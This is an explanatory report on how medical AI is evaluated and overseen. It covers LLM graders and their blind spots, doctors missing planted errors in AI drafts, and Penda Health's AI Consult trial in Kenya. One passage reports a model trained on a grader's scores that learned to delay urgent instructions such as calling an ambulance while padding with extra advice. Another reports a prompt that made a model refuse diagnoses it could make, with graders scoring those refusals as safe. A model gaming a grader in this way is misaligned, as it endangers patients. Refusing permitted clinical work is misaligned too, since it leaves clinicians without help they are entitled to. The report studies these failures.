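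Most of the corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to overrate answers that sounded caring but left out a necessary safety step. It also sometimes missed cases where a model changed its advice without a clinical reason when the patient's demographics changed.

Feier and colleagues, who all work for the healthcare AI company John Snow Labs, don't report the share of scores that reviewers changed, so the grader's error rate can't be calculated from their study. GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models tested, and came second. A high average could hide a failure, as when Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario.

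Omissions, such as a missing safety step, may be the graders' main weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an experiment from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which graders compared intact clinical notes with copies that had one fact removed. Across eight designs, graders detected added or altered facts well, but distinguished intact notes from those with a missing fact only slightly better than chance. Telling the graders to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. Detection partly recovered only when they checked each fact in the conversation against the note, much as the Tortus doctors had done by hand. This weakness is serious because omissions made up most of the major errors in the Tortus notes and most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

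Asking a grader only to pass or fail answers can also hide unsafe ones. In a paediatric study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, graders' ratings roughly followed physicians' on a multi-point safety scale. But when the graders had to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

A team also cannot avoid the problem by scoring only whether answers are correct, which is easier to automate. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six set-ups. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could seriously harm a patient, and a second radiologist repeated the labelling blind. The team also measured dangerous overconfidence, meaning harmful wrong answers that a model kept giving when asked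 the same question repeatedly.

| Set-up | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by clinicians | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Accuracy and safety both improved when the models received a clinician's explanation, but the clinician wrote it knowing the correct answer, so no hospital could rely on that set-up. With the more elaborate of the two kinds of search, the models were more accurate but made more high-risk errors and were dangerously overconfident more often. These differences amount to only a few questions per model, so they are better evidence that safety needs to be measured separately than that elaborate search is harmful.

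### Consistent graders can still disagree

Automated graders are attractive partly because they are consistent, but a consistent grader can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the extreme case of a grader that compares two answers and always picks the first. This grader would be completely biased even though its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable.

Different graders also use the same scale differently. *No-Harm-Jury* cites Nasser's finding that language models were individually consistent but had almost no agreement with one another on absolute scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several raters and numerical scales, was 0.042. Among the five graders in *No-Harm-Jury* itself, one scored social harm at about twice the group's average, and another scored misinformation at 40% of the group's average. With a fixed cut-off for "unsafe",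 the reported rate would depend on which grader a team used.

Agreement isn't always near zero. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five AI graders and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of AI graders, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, and only 0.22 between an AI grader and a clinician, so the AI graders mostly shared a standard that differed from the clinicians'.

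The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of 11 criteria. GPT-5 usually gave lower scores than the clinicians did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro higher ones. Combining graders raised the best result to only five criteria, because averaging can't remove an error they all make. Across about 3,000 answers, virtually every grader gave perfect marks for avoiding demographic bias, even on answers where local clinicians saw bias.

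The clinicians tended to favour answers written by other clinicians, and this bias was stronger than the AI graders' bias towards answers from their own model family.

### When physicians don't agree

Physicians don't always supply a usable standard, though all of these comparisons assume they do. OMNI, a rating tool published in October 2026, was an attempt to provide one. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, drew on 69 publications and three rounds of comment from 23 experts. Raters use a four-point scale to show how far they agree that an output has each of ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy.

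Fifteen doctors and pharmacists rated 250 outputs on an agreement scale, producing 9,600 ratings. The outputs ranged from replies to health questions on Reddit to letters between doctors. Depending on the task, two raters chose the same response only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", the range rose to 59.3% to 79.6%.

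Much of the disagreement was therefore over how strongly to approve or disapprove. But in at least a fifth of comparisons, one rater approved and the other didn't, or one thought the question didn't apply. This may be partly because raters using OMNI have to imagine an expert's ideal answer before scoring, and eight of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could.

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates AI that advises patients on how urgently they need care. It reports that two clinicians gave the same score on a six-point scale 48.7% of the time and scores within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. They matched exactly on 90% of ratings for medical jargon, but on only 37.5% for the safety of the triage advice.

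Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest that when reviewers disagree on a question with a right answer, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, they should settle it and test the grader against the result. Other questions, such as whether a note is complete enough, may not have a right answer. For these, the fair test is whether the grader stays within the range of clinicians' opinions, because forcing a consensus would make its measured accuracy depend on whose opinion prevailed.

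### When automated grading is good enough

The strongest arguments for automated graders are their low cost and the volume they can handle. In the Rwandan study, clinicians' ratings cost $9.17 per answer, compared with about $0.12 for the most expensive AI grader. When a grader scored the same answers three times, the kappa between its own scores averaged 0.90. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026), which assessed the medical summaries in Google's search results, had 41,180 separate criteria to check, far too many to do by hand. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, its grader agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

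Automated graders agree best with experts when the criteria are explicit and narrow. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared general principles with detailed checklists for grading health assistants, and the checklists raised the kappa between the grader and experts from 0.431 to 0.787. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* studied patients' questions around the time of surgery and reported a kappa of 0.852 between the grader and physicians when both used the same classification.

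*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports 89% exact agreement between its automated grader and physicians on 200 cases. However, the physicians saw the grader's initial rating before confirming or correcting it, and the team had used the same 200 cases to calibrate the grader. Both choices would tend to inflate the agreement figure.

The evidence for a grader also applies only to the version that physicians tested. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They want teams to fix the model, instructions and criteria before testing, and to set in advance the sensitivity and specificity they will accept. Afterwards, clinicians should keep reading a random sample of the outputs that pass. These steps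 seem enough to justify using a grader to sort outputs for review, or to track a specific error it detects well. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their full set of requirements is workable.

Using a grader to choose between versions of a system requires more evidence, since one version may score higher only because the grader fails to detect its faults. In one study, a model trained on a grader's scores learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling an ambulance, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. One recommended check is to have blinded clinicians compare the old and new versions on cases that weren't used in development.

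Afrasyab's prompt is a good candidate for such a test. Both graders rated answers safer with the prompt, but they counted any refusal to diagnose as safe. On cases with all the information needed for a diagnosis, GPT-5.5's rate of correct diagnoses fell by only 2 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 75% to 17%. Another automated grader produced these figures, and no physician has checked them.

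## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages and advice

When an automated grader passes an unsafe answer, the last protection is usually a clinician who has to approve it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. Researchers can measure how well this review works by planting errors and counting how many the clinicians catch.

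Replies to patients' online messages are a good test of doctors' checking, because the doctor's approval is often the only step between the draft and the patient. More than 100 American health systems already use AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article also describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues.

### Eighteen drafts, four with planted errors

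Biro's team asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to handle 18 fictitious patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four drafts contained a significant error. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without urgent treatment, to a stomach bug.

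PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. Five noticed the problem with the reply in a child's case, and only one doctor corrected all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Editing is therefore weak evidence that a doctor has checked the content. After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI, and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

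Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, calls this vigilance decrement. It also warns of functional fixedness, in which a plausible suggestion, such as a stomach bug when a child is vomiting, stops people from considering other explanations.

The study was small, and 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study did not measure how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. The doctors had also never met these patients. On the other hand, more than one in five drafts in the study was faulty, and doctors may be even less watchful if errors are rarer in practice.

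### Checking drafts in real care

Doctors in working clinics don't use every AI draft they are offered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts over ten months. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more to read.

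Careful checking can also use up the time that drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers compared AI replies with real ones across 146,000 conversations at a rural health system and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. When it does, a busy doctor has good reason to ignore the draft or send it after a quick look.

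*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a children's emergency department, with results for 117 discharges, 58 of which had AI-drafted documents. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. An invented event probably stands out to a doctor who remembers the child, while a wrong expansion can look like an ordinary medical term.

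Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final records. That is reassuring about this department, though 58 drafts are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the standard ones.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

Training doctors to recognise AI errors is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

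Three physicians, who didn't know which advice each doctor had received, scored the answers. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the whole difference in scores came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop might have been larger if everyone had.

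The 14-point gap combines the effect of being misled with the loss of useful help, because the comparison group had sound advice. Separating the two would have required a third group with no AI. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) overstates the result when it reports that training made no difference. The trial does show that a large problem remains after 20 hours of training.

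The same team's larger 2026 trial, with 72 doctors, was not a replication because it gave both groups flawed advice to test a remedy. A different team, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), supplied part of the missing comparison in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They randomised 111 medical students and included a group that saw no AI explanation. Misleading explanations made students significantly less accurate than that group, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. Students have less knowledge to help them resist misleading explanations, so the result may overstate the harm to qualified doctors.

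Experience seems to protect doctors only partly from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

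Ashoo also summarises a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports better results from human checking. In a randomised trial, general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with the model's help. They were checking output in their own specialty and reporting hallucinations as part of the study, which probably kept them more alert than a doctor working through an inbox of patient messages.

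### When the doctor steers the model

A doctor can also mislead a model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight language models at various reasoning settings, 21 configurations in all. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to carry out its own analysis.

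In one version, the attached reasoning came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. The share of runs in which the model listed that diagnosis rose in every configuration, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this increase was probably due to copying, since the answer was in the text.

In the other version, the reasoning omitted the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them harmful. The rate at which the models listed the correct diagnosis then fell by 5.4 points on average, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the model used for the advice in the Pakistan trial.

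Clinicians had rated how badly each harmful step could hurt a patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. These percentages are consistent with 27 such steps, of which GPT-4o would have repeated 21 and Gemini three.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. When the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also resisted correction, changing its answer only about 27% of the time when it was wrong and the clinician was right.

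The exact rates may not hold today, because newer models have replaced all of these and the main experiment used prepared text instead of live clinicians. But the same pattern appeared with material from an earlier study of real clinicians working with AI, which makes it harder to dismiss. With that material, the share of runs in which the model and clinician shared at least three diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once the model had seen the clinician's reasoning. The model presents the result as its own analysis, so a doctor may take it as confirmation from a second source.

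### Why the two checks are not independent

Suppose 1,000 patients have an urgent problem. A model working alone misses 100 of them, and a doctor working alone misses 200. The chance that both miss a patient is the model's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the doctor misses a patient the model missed. If their errors are independent, that second chance is the doctor's usual miss rate of 20%. It rises if one has seen the other's work.

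The table below uses Biro's figure of two-thirds for a doctor who has read a faulty draft, and an invented figure of 40% for a model that has read a doctor's faulty reasoning.

| Order of work | First checker misses | Share of those the second also misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then independent doctor | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Model, then doctor who has read its draft | 100 | 67% | 67 |
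| Doctor, then independent model | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Doctor, then model that has read the doctor's reasoning | 200 | 40% | 80 |

Assuming the doctor never deletes a correct warning, checking still helps, since 67 missed patients is fewer than the 100 or 200 that either would miss alone. But a hospital that multiplied the two separate miss rates would expect only 20 missed patients, less than a third of the 67.

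Having the doctor and the model assess patients without seeing each other's answers would solve only part of the problem, because the same patients can be difficult for both. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have unusual symptoms. The model misses 55% of these and 5% of the others, while the doctor misses 65% and 15%. The totals are still 100 and 200, but the doctor and the model now both miss the same 43 or so patients.

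According to Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper similarly argues that clinicians' and chatbots' reasoning errors add up rather than cancel out.

### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in May 2026 that the "clinician in the loop" is a flawed safeguard even when the doctor notices a possible error. In their hypothetical example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy. If the tool was right, overriding it could also harm the patient and expose the doctor to liability.

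More broadly, the article criticises this arrangement for shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a *Lancet* viewpoint, likewise calls the oversight symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to a cursory approval. The legal scholar Nicholson Price says rushed care is most common where funding is lowest, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). If so, a uniform rule gives patients at the poorest hospitals the least protection.

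The main argument for keeping a clinician involved is that doctors have knowledge that the model lacks. Medical Protection (2025), which supports doctors facing legal claims, made this argument before the *BMJ* article appeared. It said that AI can't fully understand a patient's values, preferences and context, and that doctors can't delegate conversations about uncertainty and consent.

This is convincing where the doctor knows something that is missing from the record, for example that a patient lives alone or would refuse surgery, and can correct a draft that otherwise looks sound. It is much less convincing for errors such as a misspelt medicine, where the doctor's only advantage is paying attention.

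Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. The American College of Physicians maintains that AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors with access to the same AI. But it notes that these tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and calls for studies in live clinics. Doctors also do worse when they pass over good advice, as many did in the NOHARM study.

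The planted-error experiments support the *BMJ* article's claim that approval is not a failsafe, but they don't justify dropping the approval step, since the doctors in Biro's study still stopped about a third of the faulty drafts. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says that for their judgement to protect patients, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can check most of these conditions before it switches a tool on, for instance by comparing the number of drafts a doctor will receive with the time set aside for reading them.

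### Changes meant to improve checking

The evidence is disappointing on whether doctors check an AI's answer more independently when they commit to their own judgement before seeing it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. One in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% acknowledged it when the researchers asked them directly.

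In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With so few physicians, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 diagnostic trial in which doctors using AI outperformed those using conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

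For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend instead that the doctor get the model's list before telling it anything. This keeps the doctor from influencing the list, and the doctor could still write down a private judgement beforehand. Their simulations show why the model should answer first, but the researchers didn't test the routine with doctors.

Showing sources is a popular feature of commercial tools, but it can backfire. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

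Wrong AI answers were more dangerous when they seemed well sourced. Physicians who had been right at first abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI's mistake, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse if the same answers had come without sources. Visual explanations also failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*.

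Warnings specific to each case have the best evidence so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports the 72-doctor trial that followed the one in Pakistan. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged across three models from other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

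The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Using planted errors may also make the method look more effective than it is. Other models have a good chance of spotting an error that a researcher inserted, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green despite the error.

Other safeguards aim to change the model's behaviour rather than the doctor's. Lopez and colleagues tried prompts that described the clinician as inexperienced or added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". Across three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that a model repeated in most of its runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share for potentially fatal steps barely changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%.

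They also tested a filter that runs the model 20 times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. It cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. That is a substantial drawback, because omissions can harm patients too.

None of these trials tested a second human reader for high-risk messages, such as those that mention chest pain or a very sick child, though adding one seems sensible. The benefit would depend on whether the second reader saw the patient's message before the AI's draft, because a colleague who starts from the same reassuring reply could miss the same problem.

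Hospitals could at least measure their own miss rate. Yesil recommends comparing unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that got through. Neely suggests planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 17 of 50, the true catch rate would probably lie between 22% and 48%, which is precise enough to show that approval alone can't be trusted. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the software would have to stop every one before it reached a patient.

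## AI Consult in Kenya: joint design, live monitoring and a randomised trial

An AI system can also check a clinician's work instead of drafting it. Penda Health, a social enterprise founded in 2012, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

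Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda's clinicians and engineers built AI Consult. An earlier system, introduced in 2019, used fixed decision trees to remind officers of the guidelines. Adherence rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, with the help of other quality-improvement work. But the reminders covered only some common conditions, and Penda's patients come in with almost any health problem.

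### A clean audit of 99 cases

In February 2024 Penda launched the first version of AI Consult. The officer clicked a button, chose a kind of feedback and got a written response from an OpenAI language model. Early on, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases, comparing the officer's notes before and after the response. The team scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), with 3 as neutral. One case had too little documentation to assess. Of the other 99 responses, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found none unsafe.

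The audit found no unsafe responses among 99, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If a share p of all responses is unsafe, the chance that a random sample of 99 contains none of them is (1 − p)⁹⁹. That chance is 37% if 1% of responses are unsafe. If 3% are unsafe, it is 5%, the point at which statisticians conventionally stop treating a rate as plausible. At 1,000 visits a day, with a response at every visit, a 3% rate would mean about 30 unsafe responses a day.

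A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no unsafe responses.

A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), did find unsafe responses. A panel of Kenyan doctors assessed the first version's responses in 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged that 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. They rated 37 of these (2.5% of the total) as major concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

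Sampling luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in an audit of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. If only the 2.5% that the panel rated as major counted as harmful, the chance would be 8%, which is plausible, so Penda's own team may have reserved the word "harmful" for those cases. The 2.5% figure is itself uncertain, because one doctor contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns and a later check found that many were judgement calls.

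Some of the model's mistakes took local knowledge to spot. Officers wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

The final notes reflected 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. This may be because good advice usually required officers to change a plan, rather than because they preferred bad advice. Most of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes, so officers could follow that advice without changing anything.

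Officers' ratings did not reveal these problems. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.5% of officers' ratings of the first version were thumbs-up. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but some officers skipped it when a case looked familiar. An officer who is wrong but confident won't click a button to ask for help, so Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically.

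### Green, yellow and red

The second version, from January 2025, runs whenever an officer types in one of five parts of the record and moves on: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and sample cases for each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

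| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees | Example from Penda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Strep throat diagnosed after a positive test |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore | A baby has loose stools, but the notes don't say how many |
| Red | Safety-critical | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge | An antibiotic for a toddler's diarrhoea, with no parasite found |

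The officer always makes the final decision. In the red example, the officer withdrew the antibiotic and kept the rehydration treatment. In another case, a blood test showed anaemia in a two-year-old who had been vomiting, but the officer had left it out of the diagnosis. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia after a red alert. Although the strep test was negative, the alert contained nothing about the child's other diagnosis, bacterial tonsillitis, which stayed in the record.

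### Loops, false alarms and slow responses

Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, this was too late because the officer had often already explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. The team settled on running the check when the officer moved on from a field in the patient's record.

The new trigger caused a loop. If a red alert about an earlier section appeared while an officer was typing notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field. The software then checked the half-written notes and could raise another red alert. These alerts made no clinical sense. Engineers traced them to the trigger and stopped acknowledgements from setting it off.

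Setting the thresholds was harder because AI Consult, unlike a sepsis alert, has no numerical score to adjust. The wording and sample cases in the prompt determine what triggers a red alert. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were often reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have changed officers' work too drastically, and so many pop-ups risked alert fatigue. Editing the prompt meant making a clinical decision about which omissions were acceptable for patients. Penda chose a more lenient threshold for history and used sample cases to make sure that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered a red alert.

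Other faults appeared only in working clinics. Penda's staff watched officers at every site and found that many responses arrived too late to use, partly because so many officers' computers were now calling the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average wait fell to under three seconds. Penda had already chosen GPT-4o over slower models that reason for longer, because it believed officers would only use feedback that came in time. The green tick also stopped officers from waiting in case an alert was on its way.

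### Visits left in red

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, recording its alerts without showing them, so Penda could see how often those officers corrected a problem without a warning.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. When an officer fixes a problem, the software checks again and the colour usually changes. A high rate could mean that officers hadn't seen the alerts, hadn't read them, or had read them and disagreed.

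At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Without the shadow group, Penda would have known that many visits ended in red, but not that showing officers the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's clinicians reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so officers were not acting on good warnings.

One practical reason was that some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when an alert could no longer change the prescription. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also sent each officer their left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers they fell into, which surprised many of them.

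The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Officers with the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the shadow group's stayed between 45% and 50%. The coaching did not reach everyone, and the officers with the highest rates got worse again towards the end.

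Ranking staff by how often they satisfy a piece of software has an obvious danger. An officer could clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes, or by accepting wrong advice out of automation bias. The measure is only as good as the alerts, and Korom and colleagues tested this by comparing the final colours with errors that independent doctors found in the same visits:

| Final colour | History errors | Errors in choosing tests | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
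|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

Ending on red was a real warning sign for history, diagnosis and treatment, but the colour for tests was almost uninformative, so it was hard to justify pressing officers to clear test alerts. The doctors also found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment.

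Shadow mode can also put patients at risk. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer in the shadow group and later died. The software had recorded several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them. Reviewers concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks. Penda reviewed such cases quickly, but only afterwards. A hospital that runs shadow mode on live patients could decide in advance which hidden alerts are serious enough to pass on.

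### The 2025 study of errors

To find out whether care had improved, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits for the full study, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

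Once the coaching started, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the difference. The engineers were also fixing the slow responses during that month, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

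The relative figures don't show how common errors were. The published results imply that reviewing doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Those rates depend heavily on who was judging. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Because the reviewers didn't know which group they were rating, inconsistent scoring would be more likely to obscure a difference between the groups than to create one.

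A more important limitation is that the doctors could judge only what officers had written. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two officers examine a child equally well but one is prompted to write more down, that officer will probably get the better score. This problem is most likely to affect the drop in history errors. Longer notes are a less likely explanation for a withdrawn antibiotic, and the doctors did find fewer wrong medicines in the AI group.

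Two OpenAI models also rated the visits, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the doctors' ratings did (13%). Korom and colleagues suggest that the models might have scored the notes too highly, because the officers had been revising them to satisfy another language model's checks.

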